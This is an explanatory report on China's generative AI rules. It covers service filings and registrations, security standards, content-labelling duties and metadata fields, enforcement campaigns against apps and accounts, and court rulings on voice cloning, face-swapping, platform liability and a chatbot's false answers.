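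Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the latest counts. By 31 October 2026 the authorities had accepted filings for 1,245 services and registered 955 applications or functions. In September and October alone they added 133 filings and 224 registrations. Earlier figures, from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), make it possible to follow the trend:

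| Date | Services filed | Applications registered | Registered share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 | 26% |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | 37% |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 43% |

In the first ten months of 2026, registrations rose by 520 and filings by 497, so companies that build on other firms' models, the group Pi worried about, now account for most new entries. The totals are only a rough guide to the market, since one company may have several entries. Some local governments also link subsidies to successful filings, which gives firms a reason to file more than they need to. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen, for example, offers up to RMB 1 million for each registered algorithm.

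The same CAC notice requires applications already online to display which filed or registered service they use, with the model's name and its filing or launch number, either in a prominent place or on the product's details page. A tenant could therefore find out which model the chatbot uses, which the public algorithm register doesn't show. The notice can't create a fine, so a company that omits the model's name risks trouble with its cyberspace office more than a penalty for the omission itself.

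None of this changes who is a provider. A registered company still has all the duties in Articles 4, 9 and 14, and inspectors can still ask it about training data. Registration mainly spares it one document and the national review. Pi and colleagues point out that the consultations and tests for large models have no explicit legal basis. A company can't rely on the distinction as firmly as on an article of the measures, and the CAC could change it by issuing another notice.

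### The security standards

The measures don't specify how safe a model must be, so companies look to technical standards. In February 2024 TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published basic security requirements for generative AI services. These barred companies from using a source of training data if more than 5% of its material was illegal or harmful. Human reviewers had to check the finished model's answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. Any provider building on a third party's foundation model had to choose one that had been through filing.

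A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, calls for audits of training data, monitoring of output and risk management after launch. It took effect on 1 November 2025, together with standards on training data and data labelling. As a GB/T standard it is only recommended, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for model filing, so a company that wants a filing number has little choice but to meet it.

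These standards divide the work more sensibly than the measures do. Only the company that trained the model can check where its data came from. The company that runs an app can and should test answers in its own setting, because a model that passed a general test may still give bad advice about deposits. Under filing, the model maker does the first check. Registration then relies on that check, though the app company still has to prepare keywords and test questions for its own service.

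### How firms classify themselves

The CAC's separate lists of deep synthesis algorithms label each filer as a service provider or a technical supporter, a role firms choose when they file. Latham & Watkins counted 41 filings in the first list, from June 2023, 8 of them by technical supporters. Baidu had filed a large language model as a service provider, and iFlytek had filed one as a technical supporter.

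The lists also gave companies a working test that the deep synthesis provisions lack. Latham & Watkins concluded from the first list that a technical supporter is mainly a firm that serves business customers through an API and doesn't serve the public directly. The CAC's self-assessment templates still use this distinction.

Technical supporters' share of the generative AI entries has stayed roughly the same as the register has grown, at 20% in the first list and 23% by November 2025. Based on the percentages that Pi and colleagues give, the register then held about 1,160 entries for generative AI technical support and about 3,920 for services to end users. These figures count filings made over more than two years, and some of the companies will have closed or changed their business since.

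One company can be both a service provider and technical support. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the example of Baidu's ERNIE model. Baidu filed it once as a service provider, for its consumer app and website, and again as technical support, for products it sells to businesses. The role depends on the product, so a company can have content duties under the deep synthesis provisions for one product but not for another that uses the same model.

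The figures also cast some doubt on how consistently regulators apply the dual filing that Yin and colleagues describe. By the end of 2025 the authorities had accepted or registered 1,183 generative AI services and applications, far fewer than the about 3,920 end-user entries in the algorithm register a month earlier. Part of the gap exists because a service can use several algorithms and some older editing tools count as deep synthesis without being built on a large model. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that many small services have completed only the algorithm filing, either because their local office asked for nothing more or because nobody has checked.

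The register partly answers Pi's objection, because regulators know which firms supply models and which run services, and ask them different questions. But filing as a technical supporter doesn't stop a firm from being a provider under the generative AI measures. If it sells through an API to companies that serve the public, it can file as a supporter and still count as a content producer under Article 9.

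### Proposed AI laws

Most Chinese scholars who have drafted a general AI law have returned to separate roles. A team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023, the month the generative AI measures took effect. It distinguishes developers, who design and train AI, from providers, who supply it to others, and from users. Developers and providers have separate duties, and foundation model developers have some extra ones. A firm would need a licence only for products on a "negative list" of the riskiest uses.

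Another group of scholars, including Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published its own draft in March 2024, which also names developers, providers and users. It places the heaviest duties on "critical AI", which includes foundation models above certain thresholds of computing power, size or use. That would address much of Pi's concern about start-ups, since the tenants' chatbot would be far below the thresholds and its supplier's model might well be above them.

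Both drafts are academic proposals with no legal force, and separate roles would not remove every difficulty. Under either draft, the four founders are clearly providers and not developers. Once they fine-tune the model on old disputes, they start to look like developers too, and a statute would need to settle how much training makes a provider a developer as well.

China's general AI law has been delayed repeatedly. The State Council planned to submit a draft to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress in 2023. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission said it would speed up work on the law, according to a monthly bulletin by the law firm Merits & Tree. By December 2026 China still had no such law.

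## Who must label synthetic content as it passes from maker to viewer?

China has no general AI law yet, but its labelling measures set out fairly exactly who must do what to label synthetic content. They assign tasks to the service that generates a file, the app store, the user and the platform where people watch the file.

### The service that generates the file

Article 4 requires a visible label on content from the services that the 2022 provisions already listed as likely to mislead the public. Article 5 requires a mark in the metadata as well, without that condition. The measures leave the practical details to the mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, which sets these minimums for visible labels:

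| Content | Where the label goes | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Start, end or a suitable place in the middle | Words such as "AI-generated", or a small raised "AI" |
| Picture | An edge or corner | Words at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side |
| Audio | Start, end or a suitable place in the middle | A spoken notice at normal speed, or a rhythm |
| Video | An edge or corner of the opening frame | Words at least 5% as high as the shortest side, for at least two seconds |
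| Virtual scene | An edge or corner of the opening view | Words at least 5% as high as the shortest side |
| Chat and similar screens | Beside the content, or at the top, bottom or background of the screen | Words that stay on display |

On a phone video 1,080 pixels wide, the label's letters must be at least 54 pixels high. The wording must state both that AI was involved and that it generated or synthesised the content, so "AI" alone is enough only as a superscript on text. The audio label's rhythm is short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI" and which software can recognise but few listeners will.

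If users can download, copy or export the content, the visible label must be in the file itself, not just on the app's screen. This protection is weakest for text, because someone who copies a chatbot's answer into a post can easily delete the words "AI-generated", and plain text has no metadata. The CAC explains in its question-and-answer text that it did not require hidden marks within text, or digital watermarks in multimedia files, because they are still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs.

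The provider must also explain its labels in the user agreement and submit material on them when it files its algorithm or has its security assessed. If news, film or the arts have separate rules on labels, those rules apply instead. In September 2026 the broadcasting regulator announced that radio, television and online programmes that use AI must carry a label (澎湃新闻, *广电总局：使用AI的广电视听节目必须添加标识，严禁AI魔改*, 2026).

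The measures have no separate role for technical supporters. GB 45438-2025 follows the generative AI measures in counting supply through an API as providing a service, so the maker of the speech model and the dubbing app built on it could both be service providers. But the standard allows only one metadata label per file, with one field for the producer's name. It does not specify whose name goes there if the model maker's API marks the recording before the app receives it. The app's name would be more useful to an investigator, because the app's operator knows the customer.

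### Handing over a file without a visible label

Article 9 contains the clearest transfer of duty in the Chinese system. It lets a user ask for a file without the visible label, but the user agreement must make the user responsible for labelling the content and for how it is used. The provider must also keep logs, including who received the file, for at least six months.

A film studio might use the exception to get footage without a visible label for a scene, and a designer might use it for a picture in a mock-up that no outsider will see. According to the CAC's explanation, a user who later wants to publish the content must first declare that AI made it and add a visible label.

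After handing over an unlabelled file, the provider has no duty to check whether the user labels it. The measures also do not require the provider to ask why the user wants the file unlabelled, or to refuse a user who has posted unlabelled clips before. If the plaster seller publishes the video without a label, it breaches Article 10 and its contract with the dubbing app, but the viewers who bought plasters are not parties to that contract.

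Article 9 waives only the visible label, so the file still carries the hidden metadata. If the user uploads the file unaltered, the video platform should find the metadata and put its own notice beside the clip. A user who neglects or forgets to add a visible label therefore does little harm. The transfer of the labelling duty to the user fails when the user also removes the metadata, or when the provider has deleted its log and can no longer match the file's number to a customer.

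Another problem arises when an advertising agency asks the app for a clean file and sends it to the plaster seller, who posts it. The log names the agency, and only the agency accepted the app's terms. The seller must still declare AI content when posting, but can do so only if the agency has told it how the clip was made.

### The platform's three cases

Article 6 applies to services that spread content, such as video apps and microblogs. They must check the metadata of what users upload, and what they show depends on what they find:

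| What the platform finds | What its notice must convey | Matching value in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata that clearly marks the file as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No metadata label, but the user declares that AI made the content | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
| No metadata label and no declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other signs of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |

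In each case the platform must place a conspicuous notice around the published content and add its own name or code, and its own number for the content, to the metadata. It must also give users a way to label content and remind them to declare AI content.

Surprisingly, content that a user declares as AI-generated gets a weaker notice ("may be") than undeclared content with intact metadata. A clip with "AI-generated" printed across its opening frame, but no metadata, is only labelled "suspected". The caution makes some sense, since users can also make false declarations. Someone could label real footage of a factory accident as AI to discredit it. Article 10 forbids labelling that improperly harms other people's rights, but a platform can't easily spot it.

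Read literally, Article 6 does not require a platform to show a "suspected" notice on a file that another platform has already marked as suspected. Suppose one platform suspects that a clip is AI-generated, writes the value 3 into its metadata and lets a user download it. The user then uploads the clip to a second platform. Article 6's second and third cases do not apply because the second platform finds a metadata label, and the first does not apply because that label does not "clearly" mark the clip as AI-generated. The sensible course is still to show the notice again.

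The measures require platforms to add a missing label to a clip, but not to remove the clip for lacking one. The measures also have no appeal procedure for a user whose real video gets a "suspected" notice.

### App stores and users

When an app store reviews an app for listing, it must ask the developer whether the app generates AI content. If it does, the store must check the developer's material on labelling, but it doesn't have to generate a test video and look for the mark. The stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo have gone further and begun to recheck apps already on sale, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The CAC's Chinese notice describes this as sampling and retesting. None of these checks cover services that people use through a website or an API.

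Article 10 requires a user who publishes AI content to declare it and use the platform's labelling function. This duty applies only to published content, so it does not cover an AI voice message sent to one friend.

The same article forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to provide tools or services that help others do so. The 2022 provisions already banned removal, but the ban on tools is new. It presumably covers an app sold for removing AI labels. It is less likely to cover an ordinary video converter that drops metadata as a side effect, because "malicious" suggests intent.

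### One video, posted once and reposted twice

The metadata label is a short line of text under the heading "AIGC" (AI-generated content). It has seven fields, which GB 45438-2025 defines in an annex that is binding:

- `Label` is 1 if AI made the content, 2 if it may have done and 3 if the platform suspects it.
- `ContentProducer` is the name or code of the generating service.
- `ProduceID` is that service's unique number for the content.
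- `ReservedCode1` is a space the generating service can use to protect the content or the label against tampering.
- `ContentPropagator` is the name or code of the platform that spreads the content.
- `PropagateID` is that platform's unique number for the content.
- `ReservedCode2` is a space for the platform's own protection.

Values must consist mainly of basic single-byte characters, so a Chinese company will normally appear as a code or in Latin letters.

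Suppose the plaster seller generates the whole advertisement, pictures and voice, in one app and posts it on platform A. A stranger downloads it and reposts it on platform B, and someone else downloads it there and reposts it on platform C. All three platforms follow the rules, and nobody tampers with the file. The codes here are invented:

| Field | Export from the app | Posted on A | Reposted on B | Reposted on C |
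|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Label` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `ContentProducer` | DUBAPP | DUBAPP | DUBAPP | DUBAPP |
| `ProduceID` | D-1001 | D-1001 | D-1001 | D-1001 |
| `ReservedCode1` | App's check code | App's check code | App's check code | App's check code |
| `ContentPropagator` | DUBAPP | PLATFORM-A | PLATFORM-B | PLATFORM-C |
| `PropagateID` | D-1001 | A-204 | B-877 | C-310 |
| `ReservedCode2` | Empty | A's check code | B's check code | C's check code |

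In the first column, the app fills the platform's two fields with its own details, as the standard requires when a service first writes the label. Each platform then puts its own name there. The standard doesn't expressly require platform B to overwrite platform A's name, but a file can have only one metadata label, with one field for the platform's name, so overwriting is the natural result.

By the time the clip reaches platform C, its file identifies the app that made it and platform C, but no longer identifies platforms A and B. An investigator can ask the app which customer made item D-1001 and ask platform C which account posted item C-310. To find A and B, the investigator would have to ask the person who posted the clip on C where it came from, then ask the person who posted it on B the same question, or search each platform for copies.

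The file never had fields for who made or posted the clip, the date, the company whose model the app runs on, or whether an AI agent posted it. The companies keep uploaders' identities in their own records, which may be gone after six months.

Editing loses more of the metadata. The real plaster advertisement was a cloned voice laid over ordinary product shots. If the employee joined them in an editing program without AI functions, the measures don't cover that program, and its provider has no duty to copy the recording's metadata into the finished video. If the voice came from one AI service and the pictures from another, a single `ContentProducer` field can't properly identify both.

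In the standard's example of a check code, the generating service signs the metadata and stores the result in `ReservedCode1`. The standard doesn't specify which fields to sign. If the signature covers the platform's fields, it will stop matching when platform A changes them at the first upload. In August 2025, TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, tried to fill in some of this technical detail with six practice guidelines, which cover metadata for each file type, metadata security and a framework for detection, according to MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025).

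### Enforcement over labels

The CAC began to act against apps within three months, announcing enforcement action over missing labels on 25 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* (2025) lists this as an action under the labelling measures. Regulators summoned the operators of a "batch" of apps, set deadlines for corrections, and had apps removed from stores or shut down, according to MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025).

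The best-known case followed on 28 April 2026 and concerned three products of Douyin's owner, ByteDance: the video editor Jianying, whose international version is CapCut; Maoxiang, or Catbox, where users create and talk to virtual characters; and Jimeng, or Dreamina, which generates pictures and video. The CAC said inspections had found that the products did not effectively label AI content. Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, reports that local cyberspace offices summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible. Reuters noted that the CAC's statement gave no details of the staff penalties.

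The notice cites the Cybersecurity Law, the generative AI measures and the labelling measures, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). The generative AI measures are probably the important ones, because they can support a warning, while the labelling measures rank too low to do so. Accounts of the notice mention no fine, which fits the weak legal basis for fining a missing label. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026), a translation of the notice, doesn't specify whether the visible labels, the metadata or both were at fault. The regulator held all three products responsible as services that generate content, although their parent company also runs one of the largest platforms for spreading it.

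Users have lost accounts in far greater numbers. In February 2026, TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) reported that a campaign had led to penalties for 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items. Some of those accounts had also impersonated public figures or invented incidents, so the missing label was not always the main offence. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives a much higher number in May, but it is an AI-written summary in an incident database, and its figure may include earlier penalties.

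From 14 June 2026, the main short-video platforms required uploaders of AI content to select a label, according to a commentary on the finance site CNFOL. This goes beyond the measures, which only require platforms to remind users to declare such content.

On 10 July the CAC published results from its wider drive on short-video labels, which began in May. According to the notice, as carried by the *Beijing News*, the main platforms removed more than 241,000 videos, acted against more than 21,000 accounts, and corrected or added labels more than 1.275 million times. Platforms corrected or added labels about five times as often as they removed videos, so they were mostly doing what Article 6 requires. But these figures are poor evidence about AI, because the drive covers staged and fictional clips of every kind and it is unclear how many of the videos involved AI. The examples the CAC named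 include actors posing as delivery riders with small children and invented quarrels between mothers-in-law and daughters-in-law.

The CAC counts what regulators and platforms caught but gives no total to compare it with. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that China produced more than 2 billion AI audio and video clips in 2025, 14 times as many as the year before. The 543,000 items removed by February are less than 0.03% of that number. The share might be so low because nearly everyone complies, because platforms miss nearly all violations, or because most of the clips never went online. To find out which, a researcher would have to upload a known set of AI clips, some with their metadata removed, and count how many appear with the right notice.

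China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) links increased enforcement of AI rules partly to the labelling requirements. More penalties could reflect worse compliance or more inspections, and we can't tell which from the published numbers.

### Stripped metadata and the duty to detect

The most common objection to a scheme like this is that metadata is easy to remove. Recording or photographing a screen creates a new file without the original metadata, and many apps discard metadata when they compress a video. Someone who passes the clip on may not know it was ever labeled, in which case the ban on malicious removal does not apply.

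A digital watermark, a pattern hidden in the picture or sound itself, would survive some of this. China encourages watermarks but doesn't require them. The optional check codes can expose a forged or altered label, but they can't show that an unlabeled file used to have one.

Platforms do not rely on metadata alone. If the label is missing, the platform still has to ask the user whether the clip is synthetic. If the user says nothing, the third case in Article 6 covers clips that the platform suspects are synthetic. So if a seller removed the label from the plaster video, the platform would still put a notice beside it if it suspected the video was synthetic.

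The effect of this depends on how thoroughly platforms check for AI content. Article 6 specifies what a platform must do once it has "detected" signs of AI, but sets no minimum standard for detection. A small forum with no detection software could argue that it never suspected anything. The CAC evidently expects more from large companies. In September 2026 it reported that Douyin, Kuaishou, Weibo, Bilibili and others had improved their detection models and expanded their databases of faces, voices and known violations. Such databases work best for famous people. They might well help a platform identify the actress in the plaster advertisement, but probably not the colleague in the nightclub clip.

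Detectors also miss AI-made clips and flag real ones. Suppose a platform receives 10 million unlabelled clips in a day, 1 million of them made with AI, and its detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the real ones. It would mark 900,000 AI-made clips, miss 100,000 and put a "suspected" notice on 180,000 real videos, so one notice in six would be wrong. The platform could reduce these false flags by marking only the clearest cases, but it would miss more AI-made clips. The measures leave that choice to the platform. Because the "suspected" notice is mildly worded, a mistaken notice does less harm than a mistaken removal would.

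Detection also can't restore everything that metadata provides. The CAC wanted labels to show what is AI-generated, who generated it and where it came from. A good detector can identify only whether something is AI-generated. When platform B flags a stripped copy of the plaster video, it writes its own name and number into the file, but it can't tell that the clip came from the dubbing app, so the trail now starts at B. Viewers are still warned, but the actress, who wants to know who cloned her voice, can trace the video only to the account that posted this copy.

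The dubbing app could close part of that gap if it kept a digital fingerprint of each clip it produced and let platforms compare uploads against them. A match would identify the customer even if the clip had been screen-recorded, provided the fingerprint was robust enough. Article 12 tells providers to strengthen the sharing of label information to help fight crime, but neither the measures nor GB 45438-2025 requires anyone to build such a system.

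## Whom have Chinese regulators and courts held responsible?

Only some of the cases in which Chinese authorities have held someone responsible for synthetic media involve missing labels. The CAC and its local offices mostly act against people who post harmful content and services that generate or host it. Courts hear private claims and have ordered some companies to pay even though they have no duties under the CAC's rules.

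### The 2026 campaign

In early September 2026 Xinhua reported interim results from a nationwide campaign against the misuse of AI tools. Cyberspace authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content, acted against more than 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign targeted false information made with AI, violent or vulgar content, impersonation of real people and content that infringes the rights of minors.

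The authorities acted against about twenty accounts for every website or app. There are far more accounts than apps, and a platform can close an account much more easily than a regulator can close a business, so this ratio doesn't mean that the authorities blame users more.

Some of the CAC's published examples were social media accounts that used face- and voice-swapping tools to impersonate public figures, so their owners were users under the deep synthesis provisions. The others were websites and platforms that host AI agents, which the CAC penalised over sexually explicit cover images, profile descriptions and dialogue, and other content harmful to minors. A model writes the dialogue, but on many such services a user chooses the picture and writes the profile. Holding the host responsible for all of this content fits a provider's duty to review inputs and outputs.

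Xinhua's examples include no company that only supplied a model or tool for someone else's service. But Article 22 allows regulators to punish technical supporters, and the CAC publishes only some of its cases, so the examples don't show that suppliers go unpunished. Regulators can also regulate the largest model makers through their own consumer products. According to the CAC, ByteDance has tightened its review of training material and output for Doubao, as have Tencent for Yuanbao, Alibaba for Qwen and Baidu for Ernie Bot. Other firms' apps may benefit if these companies rent out models trained on the cleaner material.

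Beijing's local office also told platforms to upgrade their review systems to catch new variants of banned material. Shanghai's office pushed platforms to audit themselves and published material on AI risks for the public.

Xinhua's figures do not separate warnings, closures and fines. A platform that leaves obscene agents online after a warning is a likely target for the Cybersecurity Law's maximum fine of RMB 10 million. That fine applies to network operators, so the people who made the agents are more likely to lose their accounts.

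### Ten cases, from supplier to user

People who want compensation have to go to court. China has no binding precedent, so a court in Shanghai need not follow one in Guangzhou (Ran, Huang and colleagues, *China GenAI Litigation Update*, 2026). The rulings still show how judges reason about each party's responsibility. The Beijing cases below come from *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), the Beijing Internet Court's summaries of eight AI disputes. The dates and sums in the copyright cases come from *China Trends and Developments* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

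| Case | Defendants | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ultraman, Guangzhou, February 2024 | Website that generated pictures with another firm's model | Liable for direct infringement; RMB 10,000 |
| Ultraman, Hangzhou, appeal, December 2024 | Platform on which users trained their own add-on models | Liable for contributing to infringement; RMB 30,000, including expenses |
| Medusa, Shanghai, November 2025 | User and AI platform | User liable; platform not liable |
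| Cloned voice of an actor, Beijing | Five companies along one supply chain | Two pay compensation; one of these and a third company apologise |
| Cloned voice of a parenting expert, Beijing | Bookseller that used an influencer to advertise | Jointly liable with the influencer; apology, compensation and costs |
| Video blogger, Beijing | Face-swap app that used a third party's technology | Liable for misusing personal information; apology and compensation |
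| AI companion, Beijing | App on which users created a celebrity's double | Liable; apology and compensation |
| Group chat, Beijing | User who made degrading pictures of another member | Liable; apology and compensation |
| Virtual characters, Beijing | Seller of copied character models, and the marketplace | Seller pays; marketplace not liable |
| False admissions information, Hangzhou, 2025 | Chatbot company with its own model | Not liable; court dismissed a claim for RMB 9,999 |

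The case of the actor's voice involved a chain of companies. A media company had hired the actor to make recordings and owned the copyright in them. It gave the audio to a software company, which used a single recording to build a text-to-speech product. The software company sold the product on another company's cloud platform. A reseller then ordered it for an app company, which called the voice through an API and offered it on its own platform without altering it. The actor found the clone after works using it had spread on well-known apps.

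The court held that a person has rights in a synthetic voice if the public, or listeners in the relevant field, can recognise that person by its timbre, intonation and manner of speaking. The media company's copyright in the recordings did not include a right to let others use the actor's voice with AI. The media company and the software company that relied on its permission had therefore infringed the actor's rights and had to pay damages. The court found that the cloud platform, the reseller and the app company were not at fault, so they owed no damages. The app company still had to apologise in writing, as did the software company.

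This result looks odd compared with the deep synthesis provisions. The app company is plainly the service provider, which has the most duties under the provisions, but it paid nothing. The software company looks most like a technical supporter. The media company has no role in the provisions, since it ran no service and supplied no technology. It had to pay because it had given away a right it did not own. The regulatory roles do not appear in the court's summary.

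The dubbing app in the plaster example could not rely on this ruling so easily, because it makes the voice clone itself from a sample that a customer uploads, whereas the Beijing app company had bought a finished voice through ordinary contracts. The dubbing app's operator must also realize that many of those samples come from people who have never heard of the app.

### Sellers, apps and marketplaces

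A seller can be liable even if it did not use any AI tool. In the parenting expert's case, a company that sold family education books online commissioned an influencer to promote them. The influencer's videos combined footage of the expert's public lectures with a cloned voice. The company earned money from the promotion, and the sales platform's rules let the company review the videos. The court held that the company should have foreseen the problem and checked whether the influencer had permission. A seller cannot avoid liability by arguing that it cooperated passively or took no part in production.

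This may be the most useful ruling for the actress in the plaster advertisement. Even if the seller hires an agency and never uses the dubbing app itself, a court that follows the Beijing reasoning could hold both liable, provided that the seller could have checked the advertisement.

In the video blogger's case, a company used the blogger's clips as templates for a face-swap app, replaced the blogger's face with another and charged users a membership fee. The company argued that it had processed no personal information because a third party supplied the swapping technology. The court rejected this argument because the company had collected videos containing the blogger's face and had them merged with new faces without consent. But it found no breach of the blogger's right to their own likeness, because nobody would recognise the blogger from the make-up, costume and lighting that remained.

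The consent rule in the deep synthesis provisions may not protect the dancer in the nightclub example, but the dancer could make the same claim, because the court treated removing a person's face as processing that person's facial data. The court ordered the app company to pay and did not shift responsibility to the supplier, which was not a party to the case.

The companion case concerned a bookkeeping app that let users create AI characters, choose their relationship to them and upload pictures. Many users chose the same public figure. The company argued that it provided only a technical service because users had uploaded the material. But its algorithms sorted the characters by relationship, recommended them to other users and sent users pictures and flirtatious lines to match the conversation. The court concluded that the company had organised and encouraged the creation of the public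 figure's AI double, and held it liable as a content provider.

When a studio's former employee sold copies of two virtual characters on a marketplace for digital models, a court held only the seller liable. It considered the type of service, how far the marketplace intervened in the content, whether it profited directly, and how well known the characters and the copies were. An appeal court agreed. The marketplace had hosted the files, whereas the bookkeeping app had designed a product around the celebrity.

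Users are liable for their own acts even where the CAC's rules barely apply to them. In the group chat case, a member of a photography group used AI software to turn another member's profile picture into a revealing cartoon, posted it to the group, and later sent the victim distorted versions privately. The court ordered a public apology and compensation. It found that the private messages also violated the victim's dignity, although the duty to declare AI content covers only what a user publishes.

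A court has also held a platform responsible for acting too hastily against a post it suspected was AI-generated. A user had posted a comment of about 200 characters on why students should take a holiday job and learn to drive. The platform's software classified it as undeclared AI content, so the platform hid it and barred the user from posting for a day. The court accepted that the platform could check for AI content under its terms of service. It also held that users would normally have to offer some evidence that they wrote a post, such as a draft, but that nobody keeps drafts of an impromptu comment. The platform controlled the software but could not explain the result. It proved that it had filed its algorithm, but the court could not connect the filing with the disputed decision. The court ordered the platform to restore the post and delete the record of the violation.

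The labelling measures have no appeal procedure for people whose real content gets a "suspected" notice, so a contract claim like this is one of the few remedies. A lawsuit is slow, and the notice alone may do too little harm to justify one.

### Ultraman and Medusa

The two rulings over pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, differ on whether the company behind an image generator must be at fault to be liable. The Guangzhou court held that the defendant infringed the rights to copy the character and communicate it online because its website produced recognisable Ultraman pictures when users asked for them. Ran and colleagues read the judgment as strict liability (liability without fault) because the court did not ask whether the company could have controlled the output. The court considered fault only when setting damages.

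The company in Hangzhou ran a platform where users uploaded Ultraman pictures and trained LoRA models, small add-ons that teach a general model to draw a particular subject. The court found no direct infringement by the company, because users had chosen what to generate and the company had neither uploaded the pictures nor published the results. But it found the company at fault for helping users infringe, after considering the type of service, the character's fame, how obvious the infringement was, how widely it could spread, the company's business model and the precautions it had taken.

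The court refused to make the platform delete everything related to Ultraman, because a user might have a licence or lawfully keep such pictures for study. An order that broad would have gone beyond the company's legal obligations.

In the Medusa case, which concerned a character from *Fights Break Sphere*, the user was directly liable. The platform escaped liability because it had a complaints system and copyright clauses in its user agreement, and there was no evidence of fault. Li and colleagues read the three rulings as setting a general principle that platforms are liable only if they contribute infringing data, control the generation, collude with users, or fail to act on infringement they know or should know about. The later cases support this principle, but it is hard to reconcile with the Guangzhou ruling.

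The damages are small. A sizeable platform could treat RMB 30,000, about $4,500, as a running cost. The order to stop and the work of filtering out a character probably matter more to such a company.

### The chatbot's promise

In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave false information about one of the campuses. When the user corrected it, the chatbot repeated the error, promised to pay RMB 100,000 if the information was wrong and suggested filing a claim at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for RMB 9,999, and the court found the provider not liable. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an analysis by two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, explains the reasoning.

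The court held that the chatbot's promise of compensation did not bind the company. Only people and organisations can make legally binding declarations under Chinese law, and there was no evidence that the company had set up the chatbot to announce a compensation offer. The court also held that a user could not reasonably rely on such a statement because the chatbot's answers are unpredictable.

It then had to choose between ordinary fault liability and the stricter rules for defective products. It treated the chatbot as a service under the generative AI measures, since its answers have no fixed quality that anyone could inspect in advance. The injured person therefore had to show fault. The court assessed the company's duty of care in three parts:

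- For toxic, harmful or illegal content, providers have a strict duty to review. The law does not require them to guarantee that everything else is accurate. The generative AI measures require effective steps to improve accuracy, and nobody could check every answer to every possible question.
- Providers must make clear that AI wrote the answers and that these may be wrong. Where a question involves personal safety or property, they must warn the user at the right moment.
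- Providers must use the technical safeguards that are normal in the industry. Those offering medical advice, counselling or emotional companionship have to meet a higher standard.

The company met all three. It had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the screen, and it showed that it had several layers of safeguards. Its model had also completed the required filing and security assessment. Neither side appealed.

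The test is sensible for a general chatbot, but the case was easy because the user had suffered no actual harm and had noticed the mistake during the conversation. According to CTILS, the case does not settle what a provider must do for children, elderly people or others who are more easily hurt.

A false statement about a third person is more serious, because that person never saw the warnings. The *People's Court Daily*'s *技术不是"免责牌"* (2026), an article on the drafting of the Supreme People's Court's guidance, mentions a second case in which the court held a provider liable after its AI invented criminal charges. The landlord whom the tenants' chatbot wrongly calls a convict would be in much the same position.

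The four founders of the tenants' chatbot would also find the Hangzhou defence harder to use, because they could prove only their own registration, warnings and filters. The Hangzhou company had trained its own model and could describe its filing and safeguards directly.

### The Supreme People's Court's Opinions

The Supreme People's Court's Opinions of 7 September 2026 are the first nationwide guidance on how judges should handle AI disputes (*最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026). The 24-article document is neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation (Zhao, *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*), but it carries considerable authority in practice because lower courts look to the Supreme People's Court for consistency.

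Under Article 2, judges should divide responsibility reasonably among developers, providers and users. They must consider differences in control and risk between general and specialised models, and between open and closed ones. Judges can therefore distinguish the company that trained a model from the company that runs an app on it. The generative AI measures do not make this distinction.

Article 3 makes fault liability the default. A statute must specifically provide for strict liability or for presumed fault, where defendants must prove that they were not at fault. For example, Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law presumes fault when a company has harmed someone by mishandling personal information. A person whose face or voice data an app has processed may therefore do better to sue under that law than under the general rule.

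When judging fault, a court must weigh the setting in which someone used the AI, how autonomous the AI was, how transparent the technology was, and the likely risks and their reach. For developers and providers, it must also consider what they did to prevent harm and what was technically possible. For users, it must consider how far they could foresee and control the harm.

Article 4 confirms the main points of the Beijing rulings. It is unlawful to make and use a recognisable digital double of a person without consent, or to train an AI on someone's voice to produce a recognisable imitation. Using a double to spread falsehoods can also damage the reputation of the person shown, or of others. Close relatives can sue over a double of someone who has died.

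Article 7 deals with providers of generative AI whose systems infringe someone's rights to reputation, privacy or the like. It adapts a rule that the Civil Code already applies to online platforms:

1. The person harmed notifies the provider, giving initial evidence and their real identity.
2. The provider must promptly take necessary measures, such as stopping the infringing output.
3. If it doesn't, it is liable for the harm.

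A user who deliberately induces infringing output, for example by entering a prompt designed to produce it, is liable for the harm caused. If the provider fails to block the output or the prompts after receiving a notice, the victim can claim against both the user and the provider. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, said at the press conference that a model's answers depend on its training data, its parameters and what the user types, so providers can't predict and stop every bad answer, but they can stop a particular one once someone has told them about it.

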